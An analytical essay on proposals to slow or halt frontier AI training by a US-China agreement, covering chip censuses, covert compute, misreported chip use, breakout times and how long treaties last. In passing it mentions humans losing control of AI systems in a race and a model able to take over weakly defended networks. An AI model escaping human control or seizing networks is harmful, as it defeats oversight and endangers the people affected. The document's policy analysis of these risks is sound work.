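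Controlling the supply of AI chips looks like the easiest part, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. But some of those factories are neither American nor Chinese. Friedman objects in the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage of their own and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and profits.

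In Plan A, as Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it, AI development pauses for a couple of years. Companies in many countries then move slowly towards superintelligence and publish all their research. The plan is meant to get most of the improvement from more computing, which auditors can count, and less from better algorithms, which anyone can copy.

Slowing down even further would also carry risks, according to Astral Codex Ten. The deal might collapse before anyone had used the time it provided, and a hidden project would have longer to work. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, and once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, inspectors could no longer hope to find every place where someone might be training one.

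### Locating 98.5 per cent of the chips

"AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most chips sit in data centres the size of small towns or larger, which draw as much electricity as a power plant produces. Customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, would lead to most of the others.

Records are a weaker guide where buyers have had a reason to falsify them. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investor newsletter, relays a Reuters investigation from autumn 2026 that found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3.2 billion whose documents called for restricted Nvidia chips. Some of these projects do not exist yet. If a finished data centre costs $40,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips. The investigation gives some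 support to both sides of the argument, because developers evidently expected to get chips that American export rules were meant to deny them, but journalists found the projects by reading contracts and investment plans.

*AI 2040: Plan A* counts chips in H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million of these at the start of 2029, and about half of them go to AI research and development. That total is consistent with the same group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, which projected 100 million by December 2027 and 2.25-fold growth a year. In the branch of the scenario with a covert project, that project has about 500,000.

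The covert project's 500,000 chips do not follow directly from the 1.5 per cent figure. If 1.5 per cent of the world's chips stayed hidden, there would be 3 million of them, six times as many as the project has. Its 500,000 chips are only 0.25 per cent of the world total. The figures differ because they cover different sets of chips. The 98.5 per cent refers to all existing chips, and Alexander also applies it to China's chips alone, while the 500,000 belong to one project. They would be 1.5 per cent of a national stock of about 33 million.

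The choice of base also affects which government should worry more. In April 2026, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American advantage in computing power at around 10 to 1. If that ratio still held in 2029 and we ignored every other country, the numbers would be as follows.

| Stock | H100-equivalents in 2029 | Hidden at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 200 million | 3 million |
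| United States | about 182 million | about 2.7 million |
| China | about 18 million | about 270,000 |

If both countries hid the same percentage of their chips, the United States would have ten times as many secret chips as China. A census that satisfied the United States might therefore leave China facing a hidden stock five times larger than the one in the scenario. China would need better detection than the United States to be equally safe, and could reasonably ask for a limit on the number of missing chips rather than the percentage.

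A large fleet is also easier to notice. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need as much as 350 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt and would need less power in total, but the industrial load would still be large. "AI 2040: Plan A" says the other side would very likely detect a project of this size with existing technology. It expresses more confidence that by 2040 new technology, such as lie detectors and privacy-preserving verification, would show that no covert project existed.

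### What half a million chips could do

An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the covert project kept its chips busy 40 per cent of the time for 180 days, they would perform

$$5\times10^{5}\times10^{15}\times0.4\times(180\times86{,}400)\approx3\times10^{27}$$

operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. The covert project could therefore train a model with about 150 times as much computing.

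Comparisons with newer models are less certain because developers rarely publish the figures. *AI 2027* describes a leading company with a public model trained using 10<sup>27</sup> operations in late 2025, and new data centres that could train one using 10<sup>28</sup> in 150 days. The covert run would be three times the size of the first and about a third of the second. Both figures are from a scenario, however, and the largest real training runs may be well beyond them by 2029.

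Over the same 180 days, the 100 million declared research chips could perform about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, 200 times as many as the covert project. This ratio matters if the danger is that one state gains a decisive lead over everyone else, which is the danger the estimate in "AI 2040: Plan A" concerns. The ratio matters less if the danger depends on a threshold, such as a model's ability to break into power grids or help someone make a biological weapon. The covert project's half a million chips might be enough to cross that threshold even while the project remained far behind.

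### How fast algorithms improve

If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor *g* each year, a project can offset a disadvantage of 200 in

$$T=\frac{\ln 200}{\ln g}$$

years. Researchers disagree widely about *g*, partly because they measure different things. Leading developers need time to discover a new method, while followers can often reach last year's results cheaply by studying last year's models, so a measure based on followers tends to give a higher rate.

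| Efficiency gain per year | Years to offset a factor of 200 |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 3.0 |
| 16 times | 1.9 |
| 60 times | 1.3 |

After that time, the covert project could do with 500,000 chips what would have taken 100 million on the day it started. The declared companies would still be ahead, since they would have the same algorithms and more chips. But if the deal kept declared models below an agreed level, the covert project could pass that level while everyone else waited.

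All four periods are much shorter than the authors' estimate. Astral Codex Ten reports that they expect a covert project with the missing 1.5 per cent to need more than a decade to undergo an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. For the formula to give a decade, efficiency would have to improve more slowly, by about 1.7 times a year.

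### Why the authors expect a decade

The main reason AI 2040: Plan A gives is that AI research needs computing power. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a covert project with a 200th of the chips can run far fewer. It would improve at the rates in the table only if it obtained everyone else's discoveries.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the computing power devoted to research, so that a project with a 200th of the chips advances at about a fourteenth of the speed. Suppose also that it obtains a share *f* of the declared companies' progress through publications, leaks or theft, and has to discover the rest itself. The time it needs to offset the factor of 200 is then

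$$T=\frac{\ln 200}{\ln g\,\left[f+(1-f)/\sqrt{200}\right]}$$

where *g* is now the yearly gain of the declared companies.

| Declared gain per year | Obtains everything | Obtains half | Obtains a quarter | Obtains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.8 years | 9.0 years | 16 years | 68 years |
| 6 times | 3.0 years | 5.5 years | 9.8 years | 42 years |
| 16 times | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 6.3 years | 27 years |
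| 60 times | 1.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.3 years | 18 years |

The square root is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true relationship. Still, a fully isolated project needs more than a decade at every rate in the table. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the project still needs at least a decade when up to about 44 per cent of declared progress leaks to it. That limit falls to 24 per cent at 6-fold growth, 13 per cent at 16-fold and 6 per cent at 60-fold. Whether the paper is right about the decade therefore depends mostly on *g* and *f*.

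Plan A seems at first to make *f* as large as possible, because it requires companies to publish research that a covert project can read. It accepts that a newly discovered approach to AI would go straight to any covert project, and proposes that regulators steer companies towards progress that is hard to copy. This includes a huge library of training tasks, software fitted closely to a particular data centre, or an algorithm that helps only at very large scale, but not a better neural network design, which spreads easily.

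In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader estimated, without offering a measurement, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a covert project could use only the remaining 10 per cent, the model's estimate is 30 years at a gain of 3 times a year and about 8 years at 60 times a year. But a fleet that can train a model with 150 times the computing of GPT-4 is large enough to use some scale-dependent methods.

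Plan A also relies on lowering *g*. If *g* stayed at 3 for ten years, a result that took 100 million chips in 2029 would take about 1,700 in 2039. If algorithmic progress ran at half that speed, the result would take about 410,000 chips, slightly fewer than the covert fleet has. Plan A therefore needs to roughly halve the speed of algorithmic progress to last the decade if everything leaks, and halving it is enough only if *g* starts at 3, the lowest of the four rates.

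Another reader doubted that governments could manage more than this. In his example, an Indian company publishes too little detail about a new training method. An American regulator with 200 staff spends weeks on complaints about other matters, and by the time it contacts the Indian government, competitors have copied the method. He expected bureaucracy to slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and had more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and factories, which are physical. According to a third participant, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation and that transparency alone would not be enough.

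Current gaps between countries are much shorter than a decade. Transformer equates the tenfold American advantage in computing power with a lead of about seven months. If each further factor of ten adds another seven months, a 200-fold advantage would mean a lead of about 16 months. Scaling up the Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage, without distillation, gives about 25 months. However, followers today learn from published papers, rented models and departing employees while the leaders spend heavily on discovering new methods. A covert project would have much less to copy if the declared companies had slowed down. The current gaps still show how quickly a poorly equipped follower can advance behind a fast leader, so they are evidence against a decade-long gap if the slowdown in algorithms fails.

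Theft would do more damage than ordinary leaks. A thief with a finished model's weights could skip training and use all 500,000 chips to run copies of the model, including copies that do AI research. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if governments delay training runs but allow work on algorithms to continue, unused improvements build up, and China or someone else could steal them and use them first.

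Safety measures could also narrow the gap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which deals with a slowdown by American companies, describes an incentive for them to agree on algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. If declared developers used such algorithms under Plan A and a covert project did not, the project's disadvantage would shrink from a factor of 200 to a factor of 20. If the project obtained all of a threefold yearly gain, it could offset the remaining disadvantage in 2.7 years.

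Other considerations support "AI 2040: Plan A". The declared stock of chips keeps growing while the hidden stock does not, and chips wear out. The reader who trusted governments to control physical objects thought most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. If he is right, a covert project that could not buy replacements would run out of chips long before the end of the decade.

He also thought spies had a better than 70 per cent chance of exposing a covert project, but he was considering a stricter agreement under which governments destroy the chip factories. If the chance under Plan A were 70 per cent over ten years, and the same in each year, it would be 44 per cent over 4.8 years and only 14 per cent over 1.3 years. Fast algorithmic progress would therefore shorten the breakout time and make detection during that time less likely, so the warning margin could easily turn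 negative.

### Misreported use of declared chips

A state or company might also do forbidden work on chips that everyone knows about. Lifland therefore divides the auditors' task into confirming that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and ruling out hidden computing.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how companies could account for the chips they declare. Both are authors of *AI 2040*, but this proposal, from November 2026, is addressed to companies and could begin without a treaty. A company would

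- log every job its chips run, with the user, the type of chip, the time and the data or model involved;
- convert the total to a common unit and sort the jobs into those that advance AI capabilities and those that do not;
- publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error;
- let an outside auditor check it.

In their example, a company that is not holding back uses 66 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. A company pacing itself uses 20 per cent for that research and 51 per cent for serving customers. This kind of pacing moves chips from research to serving customers and leaves none idle, which makes it more attractive to a company than a shutdown.

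Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of this audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure. If this means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more.

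Six per cent of the 200 million chips in the scenario is 12 million, or 24 times the covert fleet. The two estimates are not directly comparable, so this ratio does not show that misreporting is 24 times as dangerous.

| | Hidden chips | Misreported use |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.5% | About 6% |
| Share of what | Chips that exist when the deal begins | Computing in a company's accounts |
| Who cheats | A government that prepares in advance | Executives, or staff acting without their knowledge |
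| What else the error contains | Chips that are lost, broken or badly recorded | Honest mistakes and disputed classifications |
| What inspectors can do next | Search for a site they do not know | Return to a known site and demand the records |
| Supply of new chips | None, if the joint controls work | The normal declared supply |

The 12 million chips would also be spread over many companies. A company with 5 million chips could misreport about 300,000 at most, and its competitors would have no reason to combine their misreported chips with its own. But a government could put pressure on several of its companies at once. It could then use the best data centres and the most experienced staff, and would not need a secret building. The 6 per cent estimate was designed for companies that want to escape a limit, and a state that helps them cheat is a more capable adversary.

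Misreporting is easier to catch over time, because auditors get a new chance with each report. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies describe about 30 projects they have classed as harmless, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each used. If 6 per cent of the computing in that class went to forbidden research, the chance of at least one forbidden project appearing in the sample would be about 84 per cent for one report and about 98 per cent over two. But the company writes the descriptions, so an auditor would still have to recognize from them that the project was forbidden.

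Classifying research may cause more trouble than adding it up. An experiment meant to make a model more reliable can also make it more capable, and Dean and Larsen say they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. They count work with both effects as capabilities work. This is cautious, but it gives companies an incentive to describe the same work in other terms. Two governments could also agree on every log entry and still disagree about the total if they classified some entries differently.

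### Which checks exist and which do not

Governments can already search satellite images for large data centres, track electricity use and read sales records. Companies already log much of what their chips do so they can bill customers, but a hostile verifier would have little reason to trust those logs as they stand.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to check which jobs an operator's machines have run. Network taps copy the data passing between machines. A small, simple computer that both sides can inspect then takes a digital fingerprint of each record, so the operator cannot change the record later without being caught. The verifier later reruns a random sample of the recorded jobs on machines with no outside connection and checks whether the results match. If 1 per cent of the jobs were forbidden, a random sample of 300 would include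 at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

Rerunning a job is difficult because the same model can give slightly different output the second time even when nobody has cheated, so inspectors need to know how large a difference counts as a mismatch. The taps also record only the machines they are attached to, so the method does not cover the hidden 1.5 per cent.

Some evasion within declared data centres looks manageable. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study developers who split or alter their workloads to avoid a rule. They derive a possible detection method from what a cloud provider can realistically observe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, covers more methods, including built-in chip features, checks on electrical infrastructure and secure enclosures around the hardware. It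 also discusses how two parties might verify hardware and code together, so that neither must rely on the other's equipment.

| Task | Available in some form | Still to build or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Find large sites | Satellites, electricity data, sales records | A register of chips that both governments accept |
| Record what declared chips do | Company logs, prototype network taps | Recorders that work across whole data centres and resist tampering |
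| Check the records | Reruns of sampled jobs | Reruns at scale that reveal no secrets |
| Detect altered chips | Laboratory examination of single chips | Inspection of very large numbers of chips |
| Limit what chips can do together | Proposals to restrict the connections between them | Restrictions tested against a determined state |

Sources disagree on how long the missing parts will take. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for technology that could monitor the declared sites. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, the integrity of reports and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Protection against side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use or heat that can reveal what a chip is doing, gets the same rating. Both accounts could be right if the one to two years start only once the work is funded.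 In that case, governments would need to start by about 2027 for a deal in 2029, before they had agreed on anything. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which would be an inexpensive way to begin.

### A reason to stay in the agreement

Friedman argues that even if all of this equipment worked, the main problem would remain. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation that others can observe, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting that obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change.

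He thinks at least one of the two governments would refuse Plan A's terms. China would gain access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would regard it as containment. The Chinese leadership might also understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under its own control to stronger AI that foreign inspectors could examine.

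Friedman also doubts that either government could carry out its part of Plan A, which he thinks depends on each country having the other's strengths. An American president cannot reorganize private data centres by decree, since Congress, the courts and the states all have a say and a treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

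"AI 2040: Plan A" answers this mainly by describing what each side wants. According to Astral Codex Ten, its authors think China's agreement is plausible because China shares American worries about the speed of AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The argument for American agreement depends on a pessimistic view of winning. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead, and expects humans to lose control of their AI systems if the race continues. A government that believed this would give up little by sharing its lead.

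AI 2040: Plan A also proposes a threat to back up the monitoring. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each state could destroy the other's data centres if the deal broke down. Friedman notes that the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia for this purpose. He objects that such exposed and valuable sites invite a first strike or a seizure during a false alarm, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive an attack. His comparison is strong, particularly for a system in which inspectors would sometimes report mismatches that turned out to be innocent.

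The authors do not expect the politics to be easy. Friedman quotes individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent for the chance that Plan A will happen, and an estimate of about 48 per cent for the chance that the agreement, once made, would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Even on the authors' timetable, such a collapse could well come before a covert project had finished its work.

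Incentives would also shift during the deal. At the start, the United States is ahead and has the most to gain by leaving, while China needs time to catch up. Once Chinese companies have drawn level, the United States no longer has a lead to exploit, but China has already received the main benefit it joined for. Fear of an unrestrained race would then have to keep both countries in the deal, and whichever feared it less would have the stronger bargaining position.

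Friedman would begin with smaller commitments: notifications, limited inspections of declared civilian data centres, concessions that either side can reverse, and fixed notice periods for withdrawal. Plan A would then be a distant possibility. The smaller commitments would give governments experience of each other's compliance before they depended on it, much as seismologists gained experience with shared data before the test ban treaty. This approach would also take years, and AI 2040 was written because its authors doubt there is that much time.

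## Proposals to halt frontier training for a decade

Plan A would slow AI development, whereas two other proposals would stop the training of more capable models for ten years or longer. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a draft international agreement. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new models.

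Both proposals assume that the United States and China would each rather stop than race, provided each can tell that the other has stopped. The proposals differ in how much cheating they can tolerate.

### Limits on training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limit the number of operations a developer may use:

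- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may add more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training to a model that already existed.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared and monitored building.

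Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the upper limit allows, so the draft would forbid runs much smaller than the largest of 2023. The limit on clusters supports the limits on training, because sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

The draft also bans research that makes AI more capable, because better algorithms would otherwise erode the limits. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes this oversight sound feasible. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and such a group would be much harder to find.

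### Chips that cannot train

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, described it to the science magazine Nautilus. Factories would make only "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict the operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also set the chips to run only models that have passed safety standards. Owners would gradually retire chips that can train models, except perhaps those in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.

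The plan relies on the fact that only a few companies can supply chip factories. In Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Holliday, Barry Eichengreen and William Fithian note that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and that ASML depends on mirrors from one German company. Governments would find existing chips mainly through sales and tax records, then keep checking that nobody was training on them until the chips were retired.

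| | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Violation it can tolerate | Very little beyond what 16 chips can do | Anything too small to advance the frontier |
| How others would notice | Chip registers, monitors in data centres, intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections | A chip census, financial records, monitors in factories and data centres, intelligence |
| Who would respond | A US-Chinese council, or any member acting alone as a last resort | The US and China, by ending the deal, and supplier countries, by cutting off machines and materials |

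### How much cheating each can absorb

Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. The table compares hidden clusters with that run and with MIRI's limit. It assumes that the hidden chips are as good as the ones they are compared with and that training time falls in proportion to the number of chips. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre of that size.

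| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to match the Astra run | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | about 400 years | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | about 40 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | about 4 years | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 5 months | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit before anyone noticed, but would pose almost no threat to the hardwired pause, which sets a looser standard. If only models well beyond Astra are dangerous, the looser standard is enough, and governments could enforce it with the tools they have. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's limit low because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model.

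Algorithmic progress would also bring the two standards closer. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a result that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after four years. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of their pause depends on this rate. A halt would slow this progress, but the hardwired pause might still need some of MIRI's research restrictions in order to last ten years.

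Neither proposal would eliminate the models that developers have already trained. The MIRI draft would leave them in use, though MIRI warned in 2025 that governments would need more invasive controls once a model could do catastrophic harm simply by running. This problem seems to have already begun, since Claude Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network. Chips that run only approved models would help, but only after they had replaced most other chips.

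### Who would respond

Under the MIRI draft, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could therefore arrive about a week after the complaint, compared with up to 24 days after a formal request under the Iran deal. The draft allows 20 such inspections a year in each country, compared with the seven a year that the United States asked for in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks.

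But the Council decides by consensus, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Iran deal, by contrast, five of eight votes were enough to overrule Iran and its likely supporters. Routine monitoring of declared data centres would continue, but a government that suspected undeclared ones would have to rely on its own intelligence.

The same veto applies to penalties. The draft therefore lets any member take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence. Other members promise not to treat these actions as provocations, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Only a few states could carry them out, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a strike on its own territory because of a promise made years earlier. The threat is more credible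 against smaller states, so the draft guards against violations by them better than against violations by the United States or China.

A government could seize the existing chips in its own monitored data centres and resume training openly. It might need five months to match the Astra run. If the other governments noticed at once and took two months to decide on a response, strikes that took another month to carry out would leave a warning margin of +2 months, but sanctions that took six months would come three months too late. Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness. They note that breakout might take a decade or more if governments destroyed existing chips and the capacity to make more, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI.

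A hardwired pause would start with the same weakness and gradually reduce it. Once owners had retired the training chips, a government would have to make new ones before it could start training. If that took a year, breakout time would rise to 17 months, and even sanctions would have nine months to spare. The one-year figure is a guess, and making the chips could take less time because the factories would still be producing advanced chips and might only need to change the design.

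### What happens to the gap

A halt would prevent the leader from extending its advantage and the follower from catching up. American companies would keep the models they had already trained, while the MIRI draft would forbid Chinese companies to train equivalents. The gap in capability would stay roughly the same size, and China, which is about eight months behind, could not close it while the halt lasted.

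The lead could still shrink if someone stole or published the American models, and the United States could not respond by training better ones. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights. The American lead would therefore be safe only if security were good, and theft would become one of the few ways for a country that is behind to catch up.

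States outside the agreement would gain on the United States and China while the two paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Their draft agreement therefore denies AI chips to non-members, which makes those states easier to contain and gives them a reason to join.

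Smaller members would accept the existing order and have no vote in the Council. They could still rent computing power and use current AI, but the approved models would come mostly from companies that no newcomer could challenge. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that these companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. A country that joined because it feared superintelligence might come to resent paying the same foreign supplier for ten years.

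### Why the United States might join, or refuse

The United States would stop while it was ahead, before China could develop its own chip industry or find a more efficient way to train models. According to Fithian, China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If that is true, the United States can tolerate more undetected cheating now than it may be able to later. Another reason to stop, which Plan A also relies on, is the fear of losing control of the winning system.

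A halt could cost less than it seems, because companies could keep selling access to existing models. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown" in growth from a pause, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But the same article reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent and Intel's 6 per cent after executives merely proposed a slowdown in September. Brookhart was also not assessing a ten-year ban, under which investors could no longer expect much better models.

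The main American objection is that China would cheat while the United States complied. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argued in July 2026 that American courts would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure its members could ignore the rules. This argument is somewhat persuasive for research, which a government can hide in a small institute, but less so for large training runs, which require large numbers of chips that American intelligence would be looking for.

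R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing without signing an agreement. It compares the talks to the Cold War hotline, which helped in crises without limiting either side's weapons. This approach avoids the risk that only one side complies, but it does nothing to stop a race.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent four more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It credits American protection of allies with most of the restraint that did occur. Supporters of the treaty can reply that four is a small number for more than half a century. But the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose would need a much better record than the treaty they use as a model, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe.

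### Why China might join, or refuse

Like Plan A, a halt would stop a race that China may be losing and keep the United States from turning its lead in chips into a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could spread existing AI through the economy, where being eight months behind the best model may matter little.

The same terms would formalize China's second place in AI. A September column in Jewish World Review reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. A hardwired pause would justify this fear, because it would extend the Western control of chip machinery that Beijing has spent years trying to escape. China might reasonably ask for access to the best existing models in return, which Washington would find very hard to grant.

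In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, from May 2026, the analyst Matt Sheehan said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind. According to Asia Society, China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Even a willing Chinese leadership would therefore need time to build institutions that could negotiate technical limits and keep to them.

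### How long an agreement would last

A halt has to last to be worth its cost. If the chance that a key party leaves is *p* each year, and the same every year, the chance of lasting ten years is

$$(1-p)^{10}$$

| Yearly chance of departure | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Even chance of having ended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

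For a 90 per cent chance of lasting the decade, the yearly chance of departure would have to be about 1 per cent.

The yearly chance of collapse also affects whether governments keep their promises. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which a cheat risks losing all the future benefits of cooperation. Suppose each further year of the pause is worth 1 to a government. Over ten years it can expect about 7.6 if the yearly chance of collapse is 5 per cent, but only about 3.6 if it is 20 per cent. A secret project worth 5 would therefore tempt it only at the higher risk. This means that an agreement becomes more likely to fail if governments expect it to. A fixed end date has a similar effect, since by the ninth year there is little future cooperation left to lose.

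The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk would probably jump around elections and crises. Suppose the chance that the agreement ends is 2 per cent a year, except in two years when a new American president takes office, when it is 30 per cent. The agreement then has about a 42 per cent chance of lasting ten years, only slightly below the 45 per cent given by a constant risk with the same average. But when the risk is uneven, everyone knows when it will rise, which gives each government a reason to prepare for a race before the election.

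The true annual rate of collapse is also unknown. If 5 and 20 per cent are equally likely to be right, the chance of an agreement lasting ten years is about 35 per cent. Agreements that survive their early years deserve more trust, because survival makes the lower rate more likely. A new agreement has about a 55 per cent chance of lasting five years, while one that has already lasted five has about a 64 per cent chance of lasting another five.

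Parties may also leave together. If the United States and China each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving every year, the agreement would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving the decade. If the same crises drove both out, the chance would be 60 per cent. Joint departures therefore make collapse less likely, but when they happen, neither country is left to hold the remaining members together.

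Under the formula, an agreement also counts as intact until a party withdraws, which can be misleading. New START entered into force in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. On-site inspections stopped after nine years, in March 2020, because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. It stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty formally remained in force until it expired in February 2026, after 15 years.

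Each side of a nuclear arms treaty could tolerate a lapse in inspections for a while because satellites can count missile silos and a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance. A lapse would matter more under a halt on AI training. If inspectors left monitored data centres for three years, a government could train several generations of models before the agreement formally ended.

### Washington in late 2026

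A halt would first need an American government willing to agree to one. President Trump dismissed the risks in September and said the country had to keep upgrading its AI to stay ahead of China, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the November 2026 elections, his opponents won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks even this Congress would struggle to pass strong limits over Trump's objection unless another shocking incident changed minds.

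A treaty also needs 67 votes in the Senate, and Congress cannot negotiate one if the president refuses. An agreement without the Senate's consent would be easier to make, but a later president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal in 2018. A halt that began in 2027 would have to survive three presidential elections.

Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI risks, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and reported that they did not expect a US-Chinese AI treaty. Its co-founder Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects a direct deal between Trump and Xi after an AI incident that kills people, but says the technology to verify such a deal does not yet exist. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reported that Harris had said in July that a treaty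 might have to be considered. The two statements are compatible, since a treaty can be desirable even if the Senate would not ratify it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes the point about verification. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work records. This needs no new technology and would make it very hard to organize a large secret training run inside those companies. But it would also show each rival nearly everything the other's best companies know, and it would not reveal a project in a military laboratory. These drawbacks might be acceptable in a short emergency slowdown, but over ten years, each inspector would learn enough to help their home country restart training first.

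### The day the agreement ends

Each side's capabilities at the end of the halt would affect its behaviour long before then. Both would still have their old models. The United States would probably have more computing power and, unless its models had leaked, better models. But China might use the decade to build its own supply of chipmaking machinery, which would narrow or close a gap that now favours the United States. That would give the United States a reason to leave the halt early and China a reason to wait.

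The chips each side still had would largely determine who could restart first. Suppose one side kept 100,000 training chips in working order and the other had to spend a year making them. The first could finish an Astra-sized run in five months and the second in 17. That 12-month advantage would be larger than the American lead before the halt, and it would come from how the two countries had stored or retired their equipment. A well-designed halt would therefore keep restart times long and equal for both sides.

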